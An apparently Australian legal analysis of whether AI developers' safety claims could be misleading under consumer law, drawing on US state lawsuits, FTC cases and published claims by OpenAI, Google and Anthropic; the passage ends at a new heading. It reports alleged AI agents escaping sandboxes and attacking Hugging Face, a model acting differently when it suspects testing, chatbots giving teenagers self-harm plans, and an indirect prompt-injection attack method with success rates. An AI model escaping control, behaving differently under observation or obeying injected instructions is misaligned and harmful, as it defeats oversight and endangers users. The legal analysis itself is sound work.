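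The ACCC's stronger power is in section 155 of the Competition and Consumer Act. If the ACCC has reason to believe someone has information about a possible breach, it can issue a notice requiring them to produce specific documents or answer questions on oath. It could ask for every test a developer ran on a model, including unpublished ones, and question the employee who decided which results to release. Ignoring a notice is a criminal offence. The power works best against a developer with staff in Australia. For records held only in California, the ACCC might need the company's cooperation or help from the US Federal Trade Commission, which can collect evidence for foreign consumer agencies.

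In the Federal Court, private plaintiffs have to ask a judge to order discovery, in which each side hands over the relevant documents it controls, including those stored abroad. The judge may refuse a request that is too broad, such as one for "all safety testing". A claimant that suspects a breach but cannot yet tell whether to sue can sometimes obtain documents before starting a case, but it needs a reasonable basis for its suspicion and may have to pay the developer's expenses.

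A foreign developer that defends the case must disclose its documents like any other party, and a judge can strike out its defence if it refuses. If it never turns up, the claimant may win by default. Collecting the money is difficult if the developer has no assets in Australia, because American courts generally will not enforce another country's penalties.

Some documents may stay secret even from the court. Taylor and colleagues advise companies to consider having lawyers direct any audit of their past statements about AI, because legal professional privilege may protect a review whose dominant purpose is to obtain legal advice. A developer could use the same method to review its safety claims in private. But sending a copy of ordinary test results to a lawyer would not make them privileged, since the engineers would have run those tests anyway. If records describe how to make a weapon,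 a judge can allow only the lawyers and experts to see them, and the claimant generally cannot publish anything it obtains through discovery.

Both sides would then call experts to explain the test results. An expert must have specialised knowledge, and their duty to the court comes before any duty to the party paying them. Many of the people who know most about testing AI models work for developers or depend on them for access, so a claimant may struggle to find a suitable witness. A judge can allow experiments on property relevant to a case, which might let both experts test the old model together if the developer had kept it.

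### Whether the ACCC would act

Even with these powers, the ACCC can choose to spend its time on other matters. Allens' *ACCC 2026/27 enforcement priorities* lists subscription traps, manipulative website designs, supermarket prices, environmental claims, and button batteries that children might swallow. It does not list safety claims about AI models, and the ACCC's case against Microsoft is about subscription options.

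A complaint about a chatbot for teenagers could still fit the ACCC's plans. Allens says the regulator's key areas of focus include digital markets, including false practices and unsafe consumer goods sold there, and that it will keep acting against conduct that puts vulnerable consumers at risk. The ACCC is also willing to sue over distant forecasts. It has sued an energy supplier, alleging that its advertisements in 2022 and 2023 misled people by saying its gas network would be renewable within a generation. A developer's promise about future models would raise similar questions, but far fewer households would have seen it.

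People who complain to the ACCC cannot force it to respond, so a researcher who sends it a careful analysis of a misleading system card may never hear back. Mallesons' *Complaint hotline rings out* (2026) summarises a Federal Court ruling that the ACCC has no statutory duty to decide whether to address a consumer's complaint. Complainants therefore cannot challenge its inaction under the main federal law on reviewing government decisions.

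The ACCC seems much more likely to sue over a false statement to parents on an app page than over a flawed risk rating in a technical report. Many people read the app page, a judge can understand the harm without weeks of expert evidence, and the ACCC could ask for a penalty. A competitor or a well-funded advocacy group would probably have to bring any case over a technical report.

### What the digital duty of care adds

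Section 18 does not cover a harmful chatbot whose developer never misled anyone about it, but a new online safety law could. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November 2026. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

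A bill becomes an Act only when it receives Royal Assent. Three days after the vote, Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) still listed the date of assent as something to watch for. It reported that the duty and a new right to sue would both start 12 months after assent, so neither can apply before late 2027. The opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

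The law requires online services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). September's exposure draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), left some doubt about private chatbots because its AI category covered services that let people generate material and share it through another online service. The version that passed covers services that use an internet connection to generate material with AI, according to Called It, which relied on another outlet's reading of the text.

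The draft's list of seriously harmful material included anything that encourages suicide or self-harm, or gives instructions for committing a crime. For children, it also included material that promotes disordered eating. The House of Representatives later accepted an amendment about chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

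A developer could be liable under this law for a chatbot that coaches teenagers in extreme dieting, even if the developer had never called the chatbot safe. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, would enforce the duty. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. If the developer with A$600 million in Australian sales had worldwide revenue of A$30 billion, its maximum fine would be A$1.5 billion, more than eight times the A$180 million maximum for one breach under the ACL.

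The government's original plan gave individuals no right to compensation, as RMIT law lecturer Tina Popa points out in So (2026), *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. The Greens secured that right in return for their votes. Called It reports that people will have to show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to their harm. One harmful conversation will not be enough to prove a breach. Courts will be able to award damages, including for emotional distress, and a person harmed as a child will have until at least their 21st birthday to sue. Families may therefore be able to get compensation for the kind of injury that section 137C excludes from misleading conduct claims.

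The draft also dealt with a weakness in the ban on misleading conduct, which is that the ban gives developers some reason not to look for problems. Under the draft, a court deciding what precautions were reasonably practicable would have considered what the provider "ought reasonably to know" about a risk. If the final law works the same way, a developer that never tested its chatbot with distressed teenagers could not rely on its ignorance.

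The duty would not cover most statements in a safety framework. An exaggerated benchmark score or an unfounded pledge of computing power does not expose users to harmful material, so anyone challenging one would still have to use the ACL.

The new law could supply evidence for those cases, though. Services must assess their risks in writing every year, as Smalley (2026) notes in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. In the September draft, providers also had to record how well they expected each safeguard to work and why, keep the assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The draft widened the commissioner's power to share information with other federal bodies, which would include the ACCC. If a developer rated the danger to teenagers as high in its March assessment but still described its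 app as "safe for teens" on the app page in April, the ACCC would have strong evidence before it sent any notices.

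## What lawsuits over AI safety claims in North America show

Nobody appears to have tested a safety claim about an AI model in an Australian court, but at least eleven American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. They relied largely on state laws against deceptive or unfair business conduct, which have much in common with the ACL. No trial has tested their allegations yet, but the lawsuits show which statements states think worth challenging and what evidence they can find.

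### Florida's complaint

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. This reasonable consumer closely resembles the ordinary and reasonable audience member in Australian law.

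Two of the ten counts are mainly about deception. The others include negligence, defective design, collecting children's data and public nuisance. The table pairs the main statements Florida challenges with facts it says contradict them.

| What OpenAI conveyed, according to Florida | Facts Florida relies on |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Free users do not have to prove their age, and parents can get alerts only if the family has linked their accounts |
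| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, whose former head said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |
| ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks reliably | It has invented court cases and given wrong tax advice |
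| ChatGPT has human characteristics, because it says "I" and uses emotional language | It is software that imitates how a person would respond |

Florida also says that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers, especially to children.

The claim about teenagers is the most specific of these, and Florida has the most evidence against it. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot typically gave a short warning and then a detailed plan for taking drugs, severely restricting food or self-harming. It also wrote suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. The complaint also describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length.

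The dates could weaken Florida's case. Raine died in April 2025 and the campaign group published its findings that August, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September. Florida gives no date for the LinkedIn post containing the "safe by default" claim. If OpenAI wrote it after September, the company could argue that both examples concern an older product. Florida's evidence about the controls themselves avoids this problem. Florida says that linking a child's account to a parent's is voluntary, and that even when the accounts are linked, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations".

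Some of the research Florida cites is about AI chatbots in general. In one example, a researcher posing as a distressed girl tells a chatbot she is hearing voices and thinking of going into the woods, and the chatbot welcomes the trip as an adventure. The complaint does not name the chatbot. A judge deciding whether OpenAI's claim was misleading would want evidence about ChatGPT.

The allegation about testing has a different weakness, which is that Florida quotes no sentence in which OpenAI told consumers that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The closest thing in the complaint is OpenAI's safety framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. An Australian court begins by identifying the conduct precisely, so a claimant there would need to find a statement that testing was adequate or explain what implied it.

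To show that OpenAI knew about the dangers, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. OpenAI can reply that it published this warning. That reply is stronger against a business customer than against a parent, who had little reason to read a technical report.

The fraud count, which Florida brings only against OpenAI, is harder to prove than a breach of section 18. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and that consumers relied on the company's assurances. Section 18 requires proof of neither. Florida's deceptive practices law also allows penalties of up to US$10,000 for each wilful violation, but a violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

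In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails while the case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). These requests go well beyond correcting an advertisement. If Florida proved only that the "safe by default" claim was deceptive, OpenAI could fix that by changing the wording, without stopping model development.

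### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits in their own courts. Many of their allegations are about harm, including that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. A company could cause these harms without making any claim about safety, so these allegations do not by themselves establish deception.

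The states also challenge what OpenAI told people. Nebraska accuses the company of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT is safe, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The state is suing under two laws on consumer protection and deceptive trade practices, and a third on the design of online services for children. Kleiber's *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children* (2026) reports that the state objects to OpenAI marketing ChatGPT as safe for minors.

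Arkansas focuses more on what OpenAI did not disclose. It alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's safety risks, and wants US$10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Iowa alleges that OpenAI did not provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Like Florida, the states say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*).

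When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her case, she quoted Altman's recent comment that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. The comment sounds callous and may help persuade a jury that OpenAI was careless. But it slightly helps the company on the question of deception, because its chief executive was openly acknowledging that bad things will happen.

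OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked, and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The first part is itself a safety claim. If OpenAI used it to promote ChatGPT in Australia, it would need to have compared its protections fairly with its competitors'.

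The company also pointed out that users under 18 need a parent's permission. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or similar purposes, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are weak evidence about the small number of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours while in distress, though they make ordinary use sound harmless.

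OpenAI has a better argument about timing. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said that some of the new protections did not work as intended. If the protections do work, the states will find it harder to justify an order about OpenAI's current marketing, but they can still seek penalties for its earlier statements.

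Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in the same month, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued OpenAI in September, Newsroom America reports.

All these cases could end without a ruling on what "safe" means. In August, Meta agreed to a US$18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. A similar settlement with OpenAI could change its products and marketing, but would give an Australian judge no reasoning to consider.

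### California's case over OpenAI's experiments

California sued on 16 November 2026 over statements much closer to those in a system card or safety framework. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part and the attack lasted about two and a half days.

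California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. The state says OpenAI also claimed to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. It calls these statements misleading to customers and the public. It says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that the agents had escaped and, by OpenAI's own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

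A case about monitoring may be easier to prove than one about whether a chatbot is "safe". If a company says it watches its experiments constantly, a court can find out when somebody noticed the escape without first deciding how many failures a safe model may have. OpenAI's exact words will matter, because "We monitor our models" could be true even if the monitoring failed in July, while "constant oversight" would be much harder to defend.

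The figure of 80 may count an agent's brief visit to a website it should not have reached as one loss of control, and the whole attack on Hugging Face as another. OpenAI told the eight states that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. The figure and OpenAI's statement could both be accurate if most of the 80 were minor. California complains that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

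After California filed its case, OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Any improvement may be relevant to what a court should order now, but it does not answer the allegation that the earlier assurances were misleading.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the "reasonable basis" rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also looking at what developers have told the public. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had begun investigating both companies in the summer over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Issuing a subpoena, which is a demand for evidence, does not amount to accusing either company of misleading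 anyone.

If the FTC does bring a case, it will have an advantage over the ACCC, because US federal law treats a factual claim made without a reasonable basis as deceptive. *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (Atleson, 2025) explains how the agency has applied its rules to AI. From 2023 to August 2025, the FTC brought at least 13 cases over allegedly deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools.

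The FTC applied the rule in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado said the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text, but according to the FTC, tests showed that the underlying model was only about 53% accurate on non-academic text. The proposed settlement required Workado to notify its customers and accept limits on future claims.

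Atleson was the FTC's lead lawyer in a case against Evolv, which sells security scanners to places such as schools. In November 2024, the agency accused Evolv of deceiving customers about its AI-powered screening. Customers bought the scanners for safety, so those who believed an exaggerated claim might have relaxed their other precautions. The FTC has also taken action against NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app, over claims that included "world class AI content moderation". "World class" alone might be puffery, but a parent could reasonably take the whole phrase to mean the company had an effective system for removing abusive messages.

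| Question | US federal rule on deception | Section 18 of the ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Must the claim be important to buyers? | Yes; it must be likely to affect their choice or conduct | There is no separate requirement, but a claimant who wants damages must show that the claim caused a loss |
| Who must prove what? | The company needs a reasonable basis before it makes a factual claim, and the FTC must prove that it had none or that the claim was false | The claimant must prove that the claim was misleading; the court assumes a lack of reasonable grounds only for promises and forecasts, and only if there is no evidence of such grounds |
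| Must the company have meant to mislead? | No | No |

Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot "blocks self-harm instructions" but has never tested this. The FTC could win by showing that the developer had no evidence for the claim, without finding out how often the chatbot fails. The ACCC would have to show that the chatbot does not reliably block such instructions, or persuade the court that the wording implied somebody had tested it. The second argument would be much easier if the developer had claimed that the chatbot blocks "99%" of self-harm instructions.

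The US requirement that a claim matter to buyers would probably make little difference for claims about child safety, since few parents would ignore them when choosing a chatbot. It could matter more for claims in a technical report. A customer who uses a model to summarise invoices may not care how the developer rated its ability to help with biology, so a false rating might be hard to pursue under the US rule even if it misled the customer.

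US regulators also have to deal with disclaimers. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because the company had warned users about the chatbot's limitations. Such a warning would help OpenAI much less in a case about teenagers' safety.

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The laws behind these cases apply to almost any business. California also has a law written for frontier developers, SB 53, which forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above US$500 million, must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead people about whether they are following it.

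SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A claim that a chatbot is "safe for teens" therefore falls outside SB 53's ban, even if many teenagers are harmed in separate conversations. The ban is aimed at the risk ratings and promises that Florida's deception case mostly doesn't challenge.

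California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Section 18 has no such exception. If Anthropic had assured customers in July 2026 that there were only three incidents of unauthorised access, and that assurance counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, the company could defend itself in California by showing that it had searched carefully and believed the result.

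Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is US$1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. But SB 53 goes further than the ACL, because a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework even if it had reasonable grounds for its promises when it made them.

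On the first page of its complaint against OpenAI, California cites its general unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The general law also has an advantage for the state because, unlike SB 53, it has no exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### Required disclosures as evidence

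SB 53 may matter most because of the documents it forces developers to produce. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, argue that anyone can compare these documents with what a company tells customers and investors. They expect the number of such documents to grow. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires them to publish a report, which can be a system card, when they release a model.

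The main example is a lawsuit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and did not mention the dragging. Regulators' records contained the full account. In March 2025, a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with those records and ruled that the investors had alleged enough for important parts of the case to continue. The investors still had to prove their allegations.

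The same judge found that calling the cars "fully driverless" was too loose to sue over, because investors would have understood only that nobody sat at the wheel. "Level 4 autonomy" was specific enough, because an engineering standard defines it and the court could check whether the cars met that definition. Few AI safety terms have such a standard. But if a developer says its model meets a named level in its own safety framework, a court could check the claim against the framework's definition of that level.

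Pao and colleagues also describe how a company's public statements can go further than the document they are based on. For example, a company's system for reporting incidents may cover one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that it covers everything customers build on those models. They advise companies to look for words such as "all" and "fully" in public statements, and to record the evidence for each claim before making it. This advice would be equally useful to a developer in Australia.

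Some of their other advice would not help in Australia. They recommend plain, non-technical language because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition, and note that American courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. An Australian court might treat a mission statement the same way. But the ACCC warns businesses against broad claims, and a parent may take a very definite meaning from a plain word such as "safe". Replacing "passed our tests for help with weapons" with "safe" would make a developer easier to sue in Australia.

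### What carries over to Australia

The states have so far concentrated on product marketing, especially assurances to families, and on claims about testing. Florida also objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, and California objects to its assurances about how it runs experiments. Florida's list of deceptive statements does not include a jailbreak figure, a risk rating or a comparison with an earlier model. It also omits OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, which Florida cites as evidence of Altman's attitude to safety and wrongly dates to 2022.

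The ACCC would probably make similar choices. Claims aimed at families are also easier to challenge than risk ratings, because people who have been harmed can testify and developers usually attach many qualifications to their risk ratings.

An Australian claimant could borrow much of Florida's approach to that claim, including its evidence about how the parental controls work. Florida's negligence and public nuisance counts would not help a section 18 case, and stories of harm would help only if they showed that a particular statement was misleading. If a company had no evidence for what it said, the claimant would also have to prove more than the FTC does.

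A case like California's could probably go ahead under section 18 if OpenAI had made its assurances to Australian customers. Getting a penalty would be harder, because an assurance about experiments on an unreleased model may fall outside section 29.

American rulings do not bind Australian judges, but evidence from American lawsuits could still be useful in Australia. If OpenAI admits in California how many times it lost control of its agents, someone suing it in Australia could use that admission to challenge an assurance that it constantly oversees them. They could also use the frameworks and reports that American states require developers to publish, which anyone in Australia can compare with the developers' advertising.

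## Real safety claims put through the test

Published claims by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show how the steps of the legal test work together. Four of the five examples below are statements, and the fifth is a silence. No court has ruled on any of them under the ACL, so the likely results given here are assessments, and documents from inside the companies could change them.

A court would probably not spend long on whether Australian law reaches these companies. Google has an Australian company. OpenAI (2025) announced a nationwide program with local partners in December 2025. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and others as having a growing presence in Australia that includes data centres and research labs. The harder question in each case is whether the company was speaking in trade or commerce.

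### OpenAI on teenagers being "safe by default"

Florida's lawsuit includes a picture of a post from OpenAI's official LinkedIn account, and the link to the post contains the words "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The Florida Attorney General cites the post as an example of OpenAI assuring parents that teenagers can safely use ChatGPT. The complaint doesn't include the post's date, but LinkedIn encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and this one corresponds to 9 April 2026.

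If that date is right, OpenAI wrote the post after it introduced parental controls in September 2025 and before it launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The best-known tests of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers are too old to show what it did in April, and Common Sense Media's criticism from October 2026 is about protections that came later. A claimant would need evidence from between the two launches. Later evidence could still count if OpenAI left the post online, because the company would have kept making the claim, and Florida's lawyers could still open the post on 1 June.

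The post promotes a product, so it is commercial. Many professionals on LinkedIn have children, and a post about teenagers would interest these parents most, although OpenAI might say that LinkedIn is for professionals, not families. Parents would see the post while scrolling past other things, much as people came across TPG's broadband advertisements, and would remember the general idea.

Few parents would read the post as a guarantee that ChatGPT never says anything harmful, because "helps keep" is weaker than "keeps". The shareholder group lost against Santos by insisting on a reading the judge thought unreasonable, and a claimant who argued that the post gave such a guarantee could lose the same way.

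"By default" is easier to challenge because its meaning is fairly definite. A parent would take it to mean that the protections work from the start, without anybody changing a setting. Florida's evidence about unchecked ages and unlinked accounts is relevant. If the stronger protections depended on OpenAI knowing that a user was a teenager, a 15-year-old who gave an adult's date of birth might have started with the adult version.

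OpenAI's best answer is that ChatGPT also has protections for everybody, such as refusing to explain methods of self-harm, and that these help teenagers too. That is a fair point about the word "helps", but it does not fully answer the complaint about "by default", because a parent reading a post about teenagers would expect protections designed for teenagers.

The result would depend on how many of the teenagers using ChatGPT in April actually had the stronger protections, which OpenAI knows and outsiders do not. If nearly all of them did, the claim is defensible. If a large share did not, the post probably breached section 18, and also section 29 because it was about the benefits of a service. The ACCC could then ask for a penalty. Of the five examples, this one is the most likely to lead to a successful case.

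### OpenAI's 65–80% figure

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published a number that looks much more scientific. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described changes made with help from more than 170 mental health experts as "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". A technical supplement published the same day, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), repeated the figure. OpenAI had already made the changes to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October.

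OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways and got quite different results. The table combines the test scores reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* with the figures for real use in *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Replies to actual users, before and after the changes | 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, and 65% fewer in those about suicide or self-harm |
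| Test prompts | An earlier model and the updated one | Satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence |
| Expert review | GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, using more than 1,800 replies | 39–52% fewer unsatisfactory replies |

The 65% in the headline therefore comes from real use. The 80% presumably comes from the third kind of conversation OpenAI studied, in which users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

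Expressed as the same kind of percentage, the test scores show that unsatisfactory replies fell by 89% for psychosis (from 73% to 8%), 94% for emotional dependence (from 50% to 3%) and only 61% for suicide (from 23% to 9%). OpenAI could have advertised "up to 94%" and did not, which would count in its favour if the ACCC accused it of picking the best number. A critic could point out that the headline omitted the experts' figure, the lowest of the three, though that figure comes from a different comparison, between GPT-5 and an older model.

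The figure has two weaknesses. One is that it describes a relative change, so a reader who doesn't know the starting number cannot tell how many unsatisfactory replies are left. If ChatGPT had been giving 1,000 a week, a reduction of 65–80% would leave between 200 and 350. The test scores give some idea of what remains, since about one in eleven replies to the prompts about suicide still fell short. But developers usually fill such tests with difficult cases, so the rate among ordinary users was probably much lower.

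The more serious weakness is that "our desired behavior" is OpenAI's own standard, and a reply can fall short of it in small or terrible ways. Forgetting to mention a helpline and encouraging somebody to die might each count as one failure, so the total could fall by 65% mainly because the model had learned to mention helplines. A parent would care far more about the worst replies, but could learn little about them from a single combined percentage.

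If the ACCC sent OpenAI a substantiation notice, it should ask who or what judged the replies. People could hardly have read every sensitive conversation, so an automated grader probably judged most of the replies. OpenAI would then need to show how often the grader agreed with a clinician, and that the grader's instructions were the same before and after the changes. The ACCC might also ask how many of the 170 experts saw the final model's replies, because readers could easily assume that the experts not only helped design the responses but also confirmed that they work.

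OpenAI still has a good defence. It said whose standard it was using, gave a range instead of the best result, and published the technical supplement on the same day. The post describes an improvement and does not promise that sensitive conversations are now safe. If OpenAI's records support the numbers, a court would probably find the post was not misleading.

The same number would be much riskier in an advertisement. "ChatGPT is now 80% safer for people in crisis" leaves out the standard, the lower end of the range and the fact that the improvement is relative. Quoting the figure about a current model would also be risky, because OpenAI has changed the product since then and has described a remaining difficulty. In October 2025, the company reported that its model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, according to The Decoder. A later OpenAI post calls recognising a risk that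 only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". Both statements may be true, because a model can do well on a set of long test conversations and still miss a danger that builds up over weeks. But a salesperson who quoted only the older one would leave out a limitation that a hospital or school would want to know about.

### Google's "most secure model family to date"

Google DeepMind's blog post *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (20 May 2025) introduced a technical paper on how Google had made Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". In its example, a user asks an AI agent to summarise their latest emails, one of which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, such as an order to forward private messages. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

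The post is about a product that Google sells, so a court would probably treat it as commercial even though it introduces research. Its likely readers, security specialists and business customers, would understand "our most secure" as a comparison with Google's earlier models, not as a claim that Gemini 2.5 was more secure than its competitors or that nobody could attack it.

A fair comparison requires testing old and new models with the same attacks, and the evidence is quite strong in that respect. According to the summary of the technical paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google continuously runs the same set of attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks are adaptive, meaning they change in response to what the model does.

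SecurityWeek explains one of these attacks, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. An attacker with no knowledge of how the model works writes several hidden instructions and tries them all. The attacker throws away those that fail, makes new versions of the promising ones, and repeats until one succeeds. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

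The newer model was clearly better in this test, but the attack still worked more than half the time. Both facts are consistent with what Google wrote. The 53.6% figure is not the chance that an ordinary malicious email would work, because the attack is repeated until it finds a weak point, and a real attacker may not get that many attempts.

A claimant would do better to question how much the comparison covers. "Secure" could cover many other dangers, such as users who trick a model into giving forbidden help or outsiders who steal its weights, and "family" covers several models of different sizes. Success rates also vary with the type of attack and its target, as SecurityWeek notes. If one kind of attack had worked better against a Gemini 2.5 model than against its predecessor, Google would have to explain why it still called the whole family its most secure. It could say it had looked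 at the results overall, but then it should have a reason for the weight it gave each one.

Google would probably win a case about the blog post. The post makes a modest claim in the context of hidden instructions, and the paper with the evidence came out alongside it. "To date" limits the claim to models that existed in May 2025, so releasing a more secure model later does not make the post false.

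The position changes if the slogan appears without its context. Suppose Google had printed "our most secure model family" beside a button that connects Gemini to a customer's inbox. A customer might connect the inbox without worrying because of it. But a Google specialist, Gavish (2026), tells business customers in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A court could compare that sentence with the slogan, as it could have compared Clorox's annual report with its packaging.

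### Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security reported that month that Anthropic had also cautioned that the model's real-world behaviour was harder to predict, because suspicions that it was being tested appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models.

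The rating describes a model that Anthropic supplies to customers, so it is probably commercial, even though it appears in a long technical document. If Anthropic offers the model only to vetted customers, as it did with Mythos 5.1, most of them will have security staff who can read a system card. Those staff would know that "low" is a judgement on Anthropic's own scale, but they might not know that the scale goes lower. Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in September, so a word that sounds reassuring to a newcomer signalled increased concern to readers of the earlier reports.

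Because the rating is an opinion, a claimant would have to challenge either Anthropic's belief in it or the grounds for it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did not believe its rating. The grounds are more open to dispute, because the model often suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic's own audits found signs that this suspicion had affected some of the model's choices.

An expert for the claimant could therefore argue that Anthropic did not know enough to choose between "low" and the next rating up. An expert for Anthropic could answer that uncertainty is normal in a risk rating, that the company had tried to measure the effect, and that METR had also tested the model. But METR's summary would help Anthropic less than a fully independent report, because Anthropic could edit the draft.

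Anthropic would probably win, because reasonable experts can disagree about what the evidence shows. The caveat also directly addresses the weakness a claimant would rely on, unlike ChatGPT's general notice that it can make mistakes. A reader of the whole assessment would learn that the rating was low and that the tests behind it were harder to trust than before.

A bank could breach the ban by repeating this claim without Anthropic's caveat. If it told customers that its new assistant ran on "a model rated low risk", they might think that an outside body had rated the model and that the rating covered mistakes with their money. The caveat would not protect the bank, because its customers would not have seen it.

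### OpenAI's silence about the Medicare portal

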